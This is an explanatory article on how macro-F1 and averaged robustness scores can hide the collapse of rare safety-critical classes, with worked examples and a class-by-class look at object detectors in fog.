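# How macro-F1 can hide the failure of rare safety-critical classes, and how robustness tests can report losses class by class

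## What do macro-F1 and a robustness test measure?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Software behind a roadside camera may sort road users into cars, buses and people. A heart monitor may sort beats into harmless and dangerous rhythms, and a filter in front of a chatbot may sort requests by the kind of harm they could do. Developers test a classifier on items whose true class they already know, and they usually condense the results into a single score. Macro-F1, an average over the classes, is one of the most common. In a robustness test, they compute such a score on clean inputs and again on inputs that are damaged or come from a different setting, then compare the two. The score can stay almost level while the classifier stops recognising one class, and for some classes that failure can lead to deaths.

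### From a confusion matrix to one score

In an invented example, a roadside camera films 800 cars, 150 buses and 50 people, and a classifier assigns each of these 1,000 items to a class. A confusion matrix shows, for each true class, how many items the classifier assigned to each class.

| True class | Assigned "car" | Assigned "bus" | Assigned "person" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 760 | 32 | 8 | 800 |
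| Bus | 28 | 120 | 2 | 150 |
| Person | 12 | 8 | 30 | 50 |

Correct assignments lie on the diagonal. The support of a class is the number of test items that truly belong to it, and its prevalence is that number as a share of all test items, which is 5% for people. The rows here are the true classes, as in *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Other authors put the true classes in the columns, so readers have to check which way a published matrix runs.

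Recall is the share of a class's true items that the system recognises as that class. For people it is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Precision is the share of items assigned to a class that truly belong to it. The system assigned 40 items to "person" and 30 of them were people, which gives 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × correct items / (true items + assigned items)

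For people, F1 is 60 / (50 + 40), or 0.667. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. A system that labeled everything "person" would have perfect recall for people but a precision of 0.05, giving an F1 of 0.095.

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Bus | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Person | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

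There are several ways to reduce this table to one number. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system got right, here 910 out of 1,000, or 0.910. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes first and computes F1 afterwards. Every error is then a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so pooled precision and pooled recall are equal, and micro-F1 is simply accuracy under another name. This holds as long as each item has exactly one class and the pool leaves no class out. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, checked the identity on four datasets and found that it held in every run. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their support, which gives 0.909. Macro-F1 averages them without weights:

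macro-F1 = (0.950 + 0.774 + 0.667) / 3 = 0.797

### Why macro-F1 became popular

Much of macro-F1's appeal comes from the gap between its value here, 0.797, and the accuracy of 0.910. Suppose the camera's classifier stops recognising people altogether and labels as cars the 30 people it used to identify correctly. Accuracy falls only from 0.910 to 0.880 and weighted F1 from 0.909 to 0.862, but macro-F1 falls from 0.797 to 0.569, a drop that would be hard to miss, at least with three classes.

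Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification*, a section of a 2008 textbook, recommends macro-averages for judging performance on small classes. It points out that a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate for a class that makes up 1% of the data. In its example, Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, classified Reuters newswire articles into 90 topics of very uneven size. It reached a micro-F1 of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 47%, because it did badly on small topics, some of which had about ten training examples. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same collection. One stage of its method always predicted the common topic "earn" and scored 41.6 on micro-F1 but 10.9 on macro-F1. Checking each label separately instead raised macro-F1 to 38.2 and left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

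Macro-F1 is not always lower than micro-F1. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, Liu and colleagues measured a micro-F1 of 0.892 and a macro-F1 of 0.843, but on a dataset of dry beans macro-F1 was slightly higher because the classifier handled the smaller classes comparatively well. One therefore has to look at each class separately, because a high macro-F1 can occur with imbalanced classes and a low one need not be due to the rare classes.

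Many researchers adopt macro-F1 with little argument. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) collects the usual justifications. One paper stated that macro-averaging implies that "all class labels have equal weight in the final score", and another chose macro-F1 "due to the imbalanced dataset" without further explanation. Opitz also reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro-F1 was the most frequent choice of metric. Only 10.9% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their metric, and 73.8% gave none or cited common practice.

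Recent papers still recommend macro-F1 for imbalanced data. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of software requirements, calls it "more appropriate and reliable" for such data. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) prefers it because it "weights each class equally regardless of prevalence", in a test where the imbalance was 58 sports items to 43 world news items. Macro-F1 does give each class's F1 score the same weight when averaging them, but the scores themselves still depend on the mix of classes in the test, and equal weighting does not account for how much harm an error in each class can do.

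### Two formulas with the same name

The term "macro-F1" refers to two different calculations. The first, used above, is the mean of the classes' F1 scores. The second averages precision and recall over all classes and then computes a single F1 from those two means. In the camera example, the second formula gives 0.800 instead of 0.797, a negligible difference.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second formula never gives a lower result than the first and that the gap can approach 0.5. Their example has two classes, one with 100 true items and one with 10,100. The system recognises all 100 items of the small class, but it also assigns 10,000 items of the large class to the small one. The small class then has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01. The large class has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01. Both F1 scores are about 0.02, so the first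 formula, which averages them, also gives about 0.02. Mean precision and mean recall are each about 0.505, so the second formula gives about 0.505, even though the classifier mislabels about 98% of the items.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, a bias towards one class raised the F1 of mean precision and mean recall from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the mean of the F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores, which is also what scikit-learn computes. Readers can't assume that a paper uses it, because fewer than a quarter of the papers in Opitz's survey printed a formula. Opitz also mentions a competition team that developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula. From here on, macro-F1 means the mean of the F1 scores.

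A smaller problem is that macro-F1 can fall when the average includes a class that is missing from the test. If a class has no true items and the system never assigns anything to it, its F1 is zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn sets to 0 by default.

### Scoring the same model twice

A robustness test measures how well a trained model performs under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it is used on. Testers can produce a shift by collecting new data, for example from another hospital or season, or by corruption, which is controlled damage to the inputs, such as blur or noise, usually at several severities. Corruption lets testers score the same items twice with the same labels and class proportions, so any change in the score comes from the damage. With newly collected data, the mix of classes may change too.

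ImageNet-C is the template for corruption tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the image set. The benchmark measures average performance under common corruptions, rather than performance in the worst case that an attacker could construct for a particular model.

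The scoring takes three steps. The tester first measures the model's error rate, the share of images for which its top answer is wrong, at each severity of each corruption. The second step adds up the five error rates for one corruption and divides the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. This is necessary because some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for instance, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. The result is the corruption error. For a model f and a corruption c, with E for the error rate and s for the severity,

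CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

The last step is to average the 15 corruption errors into the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7%, and its individual corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur.

A model can have a low mCE and still lose a lot of accuracy under corruption. A model whose error rises from 20% to 40% makes fewer errors on corrupted images than one whose error rises from 40% to 44%, although it loses 20 points rather than 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from each corrupted error rate, for both the model and AlexNet, before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. On this measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, which did better on corrupted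 images largely because they did better on all images.

The error rate averages over images, the corruption error over severities, and the mCE over types of corruption. None of them averages over classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with the same number of validation images each, so a class affects the result only through its thousandth of the images. A tester can follow the same procedure with macro-F1 in place of the error rate. The innermost average is then over classes, but the final figure still doesn't show how much each class lost.

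*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) showed that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for current vision models, because images with blur or compression artefacts are common in the web-scale collections on which these models train. Scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off. LAION-C instead uses six highly artificial distortions, including mosaics and overlaid stickers. Like ImageNet-C, it has five severity levels, and its main result is accuracy averaged over distortions and levels. ImageNet-C is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, uses its corruptions but leaves out the highest severity, because the damage often hides the object. This is sensible, since an error is uninformative about the model if no one could recognise the object.

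### Rare classes and safety-critical classes

Arguments for macro-F1 are about rare classes, which are not necessarily safety-critical. A class is rare if it has few items in the data. It is safety-critical if missing or mistaking its items can lead to serious harm, which depends on what happens after the error. Pedestrians may be rare on a motorway and the most common class at a city crossing, but they are safety-critical in both places.

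The direction of an error also matters. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) rates a missed pedestrian as catastrophic but a falsely detected one only as "major", since the result may be needless hard braking. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) grades confusions between pedestrians, vehicles and background. Mistaking a pedestrian for background receives the heaviest penalty, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background and then a pedestrian for a vehicle. Mistaking a vehicle for a pedestrian receives one of the lightest. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a simpler scheme for images from traffic cameras. It sorts the classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background, and counts an error as critical only if it moves an item to a less vulnerable group.

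Even this is an approximation, because the consequences of an error depend on the situation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the software that plans an automated vehicle's movements. A false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not change that decision. A test on labelled images usually can't show whether an error would change the decision, so it has to use the class as a proxy for the harm.

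For a safety-critical class, recall is usually the first number to look at because it drops when the model misses cases. F1 weights precision and recall equally. In a breast cancer test by Liu and colleagues, F1 averaged 0.953 and recall averaged 0.948 over five runs. In one run, recall fell to 0.929, so the model missed about 7% of the malignant cases.

The rarest class in a dataset is not always the most dangerous. HAM10000 is a widely used set of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes. According to the counts in *A novel framework of multiclass skin lesion recognition from dermoscopic images*, it contains 6,705 ordinary moles, 1,113 melanomas and only 115 dermatofibromas. Melanoma is the second most common class, and *DM–AHR*, a study that uses the same images, notes that it is the deadliest form of skin cancer. Dermatofibroma, the rarest class, is a benign growth. Macro-F1 gives all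 seven classes equal weight, so a loss of ten points of F1 on melanoma and a gain of ten points on dermatofibroma leave it unchanged.

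## How can one class collapse while macro-F1 barely moves?

Macro-F1 averages F1 across classes, so a large loss in one class can have little effect on it, and gains in other classes can cancel that loss. A class's F1 can also stay level while its recall falls, because F1 combines misses with false alarms and depends on how common the class is. Several of these effects can occur in the same test.

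### One loss among many classes

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. Nine are common, with 1,000 test items each, and the tenth is safety-critical, with 50 items. On clean data, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90 for every class. The classifier finds 45 of the 50 critical items and makes 5 false alarms, where it assigns an item from another class to the critical one. When the inputs are corrupted, it finds only 5 critical items and still makes 5 false alarms. It spreads the 40 newly missed items evenly across the common classes, but otherwise recognises those classes as well as before.

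The F1 of the critical class is now 2 × 5 / (50 + 10), or 0.167. Each common class receives 4.4 more wrong items on average, which lowers its F1 to 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 1,004.4), or 0.898. This gives

macro-F1 = (9 × 0.898 + 0.167) / 10 = 0.825

| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the critical class | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| F1 of the critical class | 0.900 | 0.167 |
| F1 of each common class | 0.900 | 0.898 |
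| Macro-F1 | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.896 |

The critical class has collapsed, meaning that its recall has fallen to less than half of its clean value, yet macro-F1 has lost only 7.5 points. The critical class's F1 has fallen by 73 points, and one tenth of that, 7.3 points, carries over to macro-F1. Additional false alarms in the common classes account for the other 0.2 points. Averaging with classes that lost almost nothing has shrunk the critical class's loss by a factor of ten, an effect known as dilution.

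A 7.5-point fall in macro-F1 is noticeable, but it doesn't show which classes got worse. Macro-F1 would also be 0.825 if recall and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.825 in every class, but the system would then still find 41 of the 50 critical items, compared with 5 in the collapse. Corruption usually lowers performance in most classes, so a reader who sees only the two macro-F1 scores will probably assume a mild general loss. Accuracy distinguishes the two cases but makes the collapse look less serious. It falls by 7.5 points in the general loss, which adds about 680 errors, and by only 0.44 points in the collapse, which adds 40.

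The more classes there are, the less the collapse of one class lowers macro-F1. The next table repeats the calculation with different numbers of common classes, each with 1,000 items. The 43-class row has the same number of classes as a widely used dataset of German traffic signs.

| Number of classes | Macro-F1 after the collapse | Fall in macro-F1 (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
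| 3 | 0.650 | 25.0 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.825 | 7.5 | 0.44 |
| 43 | 0.883 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

When one class's F1 drops from f to zero, it lowers macro-F1 by at most f divided by the number of classes. With 43 classes, a system can miss eight ninths of the items in a critical class that it used to find, and macro-F1 falls by less than two points. Two training runs of the same model can easily differ by that much.

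### Where macro-F1 does give warning

The same table contains the best argument for macro-F1, which falls at least twelve times as far as accuracy in every row. A class with 50 of the 9,050 items barely affects accuracy, but its weight in macro-F1 depends only on the number of classes. With three classes, macro-F1 falls by 25 points, about as far as in the roadside example.

Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification*, trained classifiers to tell two types of acute leukaemia apart in images of single cells. They tested them on held-out datasets containing 3,294 myeloid cells and 130 lymphoblastic cells. In nearly all configurations, the classifier labelled all 130 lymphoblastic cells as myeloid. The training images for each type had come from a single source, and the classifiers had apparently learned to recognise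 the background of the images instead of the cells. Accuracy was still 0.962. Macro-F1 was 0.490, the mean of an F1 of 0.981 for the myeloid class and zero for the lymphoblastic class.

Macro-F1 also falls sharply when a system neglects many rare classes at once, as happened with the stage that always answered "earn" in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*. But if a system that handles 90 news topics starts failing on only one of them, its macro-F1 drops by at most 1.1 points. Macro-F1 is therefore a reasonable safeguard against the general neglect of rare classes, and against the loss of any class when there are only two or three, but a poor one against the loss of one class among dozens.

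### Gains in other classes

In the ten-class example, the common classes did slightly worse after the shift, but they can also do better. If each of the nine gained 8 points and reached an F1 of 0.981, they would offset the critical class's 73-point loss, and macro-F1 would be back at 0.90 with the critical class still at 0.167. With 43 classes, gains of 1.7 points per common class would offset the same loss. Smaller gains would hide part of it. If the nine common classes in the first example gained 4 points each, macro-F1 would fall by 3.7 points instead of 7.5.

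This is compensation. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) uses the same two terms, dilution and compensation, for losses that follow the repair of a tampered model.

Some classes may be easier when the test data come from a new place. On a wide, empty road, cars and buses hide each other less often, while people may be farther from the camera. Corruption also produces some gains. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined models that process images together with text. Corruption weakened a model's support for the right answer on images it had originally classified correctly, but moved the model towards the right answer on some images it had got wrong. Both effects grew with severity, but the gains were unstable and stayed smaller than the losses. The study compares images rather than classes, so it doesn't show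 how often one class gains while another loses. It does suggest that under corruption, gains are more likely to hide part of a loss than all of it.

### More misses, fewer false alarms

Dilution and compensation come from averaging over classes, so the critical class's own F1 would show the damage. But F1 can also hide a loss within a class. Suppose a class has 100 test items. On clean data, the system finds 90 of them and makes 60 false alarms. After a shift, it finds 60 and makes 6 false alarms. F1 is about 0.72 in both cases, even though the system now misses 40 items instead of 10.

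F1 (clean) = 2 × 90 / (100 + 150) = 0.720

F1 (shifted) = 2 × 60 / (100 + 66) = 0.723

Misses have quadrupled from 10 to 40, yet F1 has risen slightly. This can happen when blur or noise lowers the system's confidence, so that it assigns the class only to the clearest cases. Macro-F1 may also rise, because the system can now assign many of the 54 former false alarms to their correct classes.

Opitz notes that macro-F1 doesn't depend on how a class's errors divide into misses and false alarms. The denominator of F1 is twice the number of correct items plus all misses and false alarms, so for a given number of correct items, only the total number of errors matters. A class with 60 correct items, 40 misses and 6 false alarms has the same F1 as one with 60 correct items, 6 misses and 40 false alarms.

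If a class has T true items and the system finds K of them, F1 equals f when the system assigns 2K/f − T items to the class. Each further miss lowers K by one, so F1 stays level if the system assigns 2/f fewer items to the class. One of these is the missed item itself, and the other 2/f − 1 are avoided false alarms. At an F1 of 0.72, avoiding about 1.8 false alarms makes up for one additional miss. This trade-off follows from the formula alone, which does not include harm, and few engineers would accept it for a pedestrian detector.

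There is a limit to how far recall can fall in this way. Solving the F1 formula for precision gives

P = fR / (2R − f)

Precision cannot exceed 1, so fR can be at most 2R − f, and therefore

f / (2 − f) ≤ R ≤ 1

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, a short article on how to interpret F1, show that the lower limit on recall, f / (2 − f), is itself a proportion. It equals the number of items correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that truly belong to the class, that the system assigns to it, or both. Recall has the same numerator, but its denominator includes only the items that belong to the class, so recall can't be lower than this value. The two are equal when the system makes no false alarms.

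| F1 of the class | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.72 | 0.563 |
| 0.80 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.818 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 |

A high F1 therefore limits how many items a system can miss. If a class keeps an F1 of 0.90, the system misses at most 18% of its items. A system that trades false alarms for misses can halve its recall at a constant F1 only if that F1 is below 0.667. The fall from 90 to 60 items in the example is less than half, so it doesn't count as a collapse. But rare classes often have low F1 scores. At an F1 of 0.50, a system could go from 90 correct items out of 100 and 170 false alarms to 40 correct items and 20 false alarms with no change in F1.

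Macro-F1 can favour the system with more misses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing two "judges", classifiers that decide whether a language model's response violates a safety policy. The test set had 1,000 responses, including 83 violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
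| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Judge B misses almost twice as many violations as Judge A but has the higher macro-F1. The judges are two different systems, but if a single judge drifted from Judge A's results to Judge B's, its macro-F1 would improve by about three points. Whether Judge B is worse depends on its use, which macro-F1 doesn't account for. Someone who has to review every alarm might gladly accept 16 more misses for 64 fewer false alarms.

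### A different mix of classes

Unlike corruption, newly collected data can make a class more or less common in the test, and its F1 then changes even if the system recognises each kind of item as well as before. Let R be the recall of a class, π its prevalence, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the share of items from other classes that the system assigns to this one. Then

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + a(1 − π)/π)

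*Steering LLMs?* (2026) derives this relationship in slightly different notation. Prevalence appears only in the last term, which multiplies the false-alarm rate by the number of items outside the class for each item in it. That number is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 9 at a prevalence of 10%, so the same false-alarm rate has much less effect when the class is more common.

This can hide a large loss. Suppose two tests each have 10,000 items and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

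| | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the class | 1% | 10% |
| True items | 100 | 1,000 |
| Items found | 90 | 600 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False alarms | 99 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.476 | 0.870 |
| F1 | 0.623 | 0.710 |

The system used to miss one item in ten and now misses four in ten, yet F1 has risen by almost nine points.

Recall shows the loss because it is calculated only from the true items of the class. If ten times as many people walk past a camera, the system finds ten times as many and misses ten times as many, so the ratio stays the same. The false-alarm rate is equally stable because it is calculated only from the other items. Precision combines both groups, so it changes with their relative size, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains. This all assumes that the added items are about as difficult as the original ones.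 If the new people are mostly children or mostly in the dark, recall will change too, but then the system really has become worse at recognising the people passing the camera.

A change in the prevalence of one class also changes the F1 of the others. In an example by Opitz, a system correctly classifies 15 of 25 items of class x and 10 of 15 items of class y, and assigns the rest to the other class. If class y becomes twice as common and the recall of both classes stays the same, the F1 of class x falls from 0.667 to 0.600, while that of class y rises from 0.571 to 0.667. Macro-F1 rises from 0.619 to 0.633.

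Prevalence calibration removes this effect. Opitz multiplies all the counts for a true class by the same factor, chosen so that every class has the same total. In the example, the factors are 0.8 for class x and 1.33 for class y, which gives each class 20 items. Calibrated F1 is 0.621 for class x and 0.645 for class y before and after the doubling.

The classes don't have to be equal after calibration. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) lets the tester choose any reference prevalence π₀ and adjusts the false alarms to it by the factor

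π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

If the reference is the original 1%, this factor is 11 for the new test in the table. Its 90 false alarms then count as 990, and F1 is 2 × 600 / (1,000 + 600 + 990), or 0.463, a clear drop from the original 0.623.

The effect can also work in the other direction and make a model look worse than it is. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) tested classifiers that separate fake news articles from genuine ones. When Verma split the articles by date instead of at random, the share of fakes in the test set fell from 46% to 11%. One simple classifier's recall for fakes was 0.972 in both tests, but its precision fell from 0.991 to 0.910 and its F1 from 0.981 to 0.940. Verma then restored the original mix by keeping all the fakes and drawing random subsets of the genuine articles. F1 rose to 0.978, so the change in mix had caused almost all of the four-point loss.

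Splitting the articles by topic lowered F1 mostly, but not entirely, by changing the mix. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807 and recovered to 0.943 when Verma restored the mix. The change in proportions therefore caused about 14 of the 18 lost points, and the remaining 5 or so were a real loss.

The same experiment shows why recall in the critical class should be read alongside recall in the other classes. DistilBERT, a larger model that Verma trained on the same articles, recognised 99.9% of the fakes after the change of topic because it labelled almost everything as fake. Its reported scores imply that it recognised only about 23% of the genuine articles.

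Other summary numbers also depend on prevalence. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a system's recall is 0.80 for one class and 0.90 for the other, in both development and use. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the assigned classes follow the true ones, still falls from 0.70 in development to 0.56 in use.

Calibration makes two tests comparable, but it can hide how many false alarms users will face. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that detects early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set contained 23,176 images without such signs and 3,232 with them, about seven to one. To get closer to real check-ups, the organisers repeatedly resampled the positive images so that the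 ratio was 100 to 1. A system with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.99 with equal classes, 0.93 at seven to one and 0.47 at 100 to 1. In the competition, precision remained low for most entries, even though several of them separated the two kinds of image well. The prevalence expected in use is therefore usually a better reference than equal classes.

Tuning a system to maximise macro-F1 can also make it miss more items from a very rare class. Suppose a class has 100 items among 100,000. With a lenient threshold, the system finds 90 of them and makes 999 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.15. With a strict threshold, it finds 30 and makes 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40. A developer who chooses the threshold with the higher F1 will therefore miss 60 more items. *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) derives a general version of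 this result. A common remedy for imbalance is to raise the scores of rare classes, with a larger boost for rarer ones. The rule that maximises macro-F1 also applies a correction for low precision, which reduces this boost. If a class becomes rare enough without becoming easier to distinguish from the others, the correction cancels the boost and the rule no longer favours the class.

### Averages over conditions, and classes with little to lose

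Robustness tests usually average over conditions too. Suppose that testers put the ten-class system through the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C, and that the only change is a collapse of the critical class in fog at the two highest severities. Macro-F1 is then 0.825 in two conditions and 0.90 in the other 73, for a mean of 0.898. A loss of 73 points in one class lowers the final score by only 0.2 points. Breaking the results down by class isn't enough to reveal the collapse, because the critical class's recall, averaged over all 75 conditions, is still 0.88. That average doesn't describe how the system performs for a car driving through dense fog. The loss is visible only in a table that separates results by both class and condition.

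An average over subject areas can also hide poor performance in one of them. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared fake-news detectors on Chinese social media posts. One detector was 88.65% accurate overall, but 97.37% accurate on military news and 75.00% on science news. Two others had nearly the same overall accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy in their weakest areas differed by 2.7 points.

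The worse a system recognises a class on clean data, the less that class can lower macro-F1 under shift. Suppose the system finds 10 of the 50 critical items and makes 7 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.30. If it then finds none of them under shift, the fall in that class's score lowers macro-F1 by only 3 points with ten classes and by 0.7 points with 43. The same failure in a class that started at 0.90 would lower macro-F1 by three times as much. The per-class delta, a class's score under shift minus its clean score, has the same weakness. It is −0.30 in this example, where the system no longer finds any critical items, and −0.73 in the earlier one, where it still found five. The leukaemia classifiers that found none of the 130 lymphoblastic cells had an F1 of zero for that class, so further corruption could not lower it.

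### Classes that are missing from the test

A new test set may contain no items of a rare class, and if the system assigns none to it either, the class's F1 is undefined. Opitz and Burst, like scikit-learn, set it to zero. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026), a study of faults in semiconductor manufacturing, follows the same rule. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), an evaluation of a filter against attacks on language models, leaves undefined scores out of the average. It averages over datasets rather than classes, but the rule can also be applied to classes. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) includes a third option for items that can have several labels, which gives an item a matching score of 1 if it has no true labels and the system assigns none.

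How a tester scores a class that is missing from the test can change macro-F1 more than the shift itself does. Suppose a new test for the ten-class system contains no critical items, the system labels nothing as critical, and the other nine classes stay at an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is 0.81 if the missing class counts as zero, 0.90 if it is left out, and 0.91 if it counts as one. Someone who compares 0.81 with the clean score of 0.90 will wrongly conclude that performance has dropped seriously.

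Macro-F1 also depends on which classes are averaged. Chu and Chung calculated a separate macro-F1 for wafers with one of eight types of defect, averaging over exactly those eight classes. The system could also assign such a wafer to a ninth class, "no pattern". Software that averages over every label in the results would then include this class with an F1 of zero, because no wafer in the selection truly belongs to it, and the reported score would fall from 0.92 to 0.82. Averaging over a fixed list of classes avoids this problem.

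Leaving out undefined scores is riskiest when a class is present but the system never predicts it. Precision is then zero divided by zero, but F1 is zero because the system found none of the class's items. A script that calculates precision first and skips every class where it is undefined will drop that class from the average. In the ten-class example, macro-F1 would then be about 0.898 for a system that found none of the 50 critical items, higher than the 0.825 for a system that found five. The correct figure, with the critical class included, is about 0.808.

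## What did a driving test in bad weather show, class by class?

Dilution, compensation and a changed mix of classes all occur in a recent test on real road images. For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain and snow, and at night. In fog, the average over classes hardly changed for most detectors, but all five found a smaller share of the people.

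An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Three of the five detectors belong to the YOLO family, which processes an image in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The 12,424 training images came from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos that Yu, Chen and colleagues presented in *BDD100K* (2018). The bad-weather images came from ACDC, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced in *ACDC* (2021). Mahin and colleagues kept four classes.

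| Test set | Images | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (BDD100K) | 3,563 | 39,711 | 754 | 2,205 | 4,242 |
| Fog (ACDC) | 490 | 2,134 | 23 | 401 | 238 |
| Rain (ACDC) | 1,661 | 7,197 | 200 | 553 | 1,826 |
| Snow (ACDC) | 496 | 2,371 | 68 | 173 | 778 |
| Night (ACDC) | 487 | 2,000 | 57 | 22 | 829 |

The study's main score is average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the mean of precision over the whole range of recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The study calls the score mAP50, after the 50% overlap, and takes an unweighted mean over the four classes. Like macro-F1, this mean gives each class equal weight, so the 23 buses in the fog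 set count as much as the 2,134 cars.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that average precision doesn't show how many objects a detector misses at the confidence threshold it uses. Recall does show this, and Mahin and colleagues report it for every class, but they don't state the threshold.

### A level average in fog

These are the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the highest macro score in clear weather. The last row is the unweighted mean of the four classes.

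| Class | Average precision, clear | Average precision, fog | Change (points) | Recall, clear | Recall, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8314 | 0.8261 | −0.53 | 0.7586 | 0.7605 |
| Bus | 0.6227 | 0.6932 | +7.05 | 0.5650 | 0.8260 |
| Truck | 0.6343 | 0.6585 | +2.42 | 0.5896 | 0.4913 |
| Person | 0.6386 | 0.5733 | −6.53 | 0.5523 | 0.4538 |
| Mean | 0.6818 | 0.6878 | +0.60 | 0.6164 | 0.6329 |

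The macro score rose slightly, and the study reports a drop of 0%. But for persons, a class where a miss can kill someone, average precision fell by 10% and recall fell from 0.552 to 0.454. This means the detector missed 45% of the people in the clear scenes and 55% in fog, which is a considerable loss, though not a collapse.

YOLO11m found 19 of the 23 buses and 108 of the 238 people. At its clear-weather recall, it would have found 13 buses and about 131 people. Mean recall still rose, because the six additional buses raised it more than the 23 additional missed people and 39 additional missed trucks together lowered it.

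The detector missed more trucks in fog even though average precision for trucks rose, so that score alone would hide the loss. Precision at the study's threshold rose from 0.674 to 0.825 because the detector made fewer false alarms for trucks.

Macro-F1 would have been a clearer warning here than the study's own average. Calculated from the published precision and recall, it falls from 0.671 to 0.625. Buses and persons account for about nine tenths of that fall, in roughly equal parts. The F1 for buses fell because the detector made about 30 false bus detections along with the 19 correct ones, and the F1 for persons fell because it missed more people.

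The other four detectors show much the same pattern. In fog, their average precision for persons fell by 9% to 13% and their average precision for buses rose, while the largest overall drop was 3%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because all five detectors were tested on the same 23 buses. The loss for persons has better support from Sakaridis and colleagues, who trained a separate network for each type of bad weather to assign a class to every pixel. Persons, riders and bicycles had their lowest scores in fog, even though the fog network was trained on foggy images. The likely reason is that fog reduces contrast, which matters most for small, distant objects.

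The study's formula for a drop makes the compensation hard to spot:

Drop (%) = max(0, (clear score − bad-weather score) / clear score × 100)

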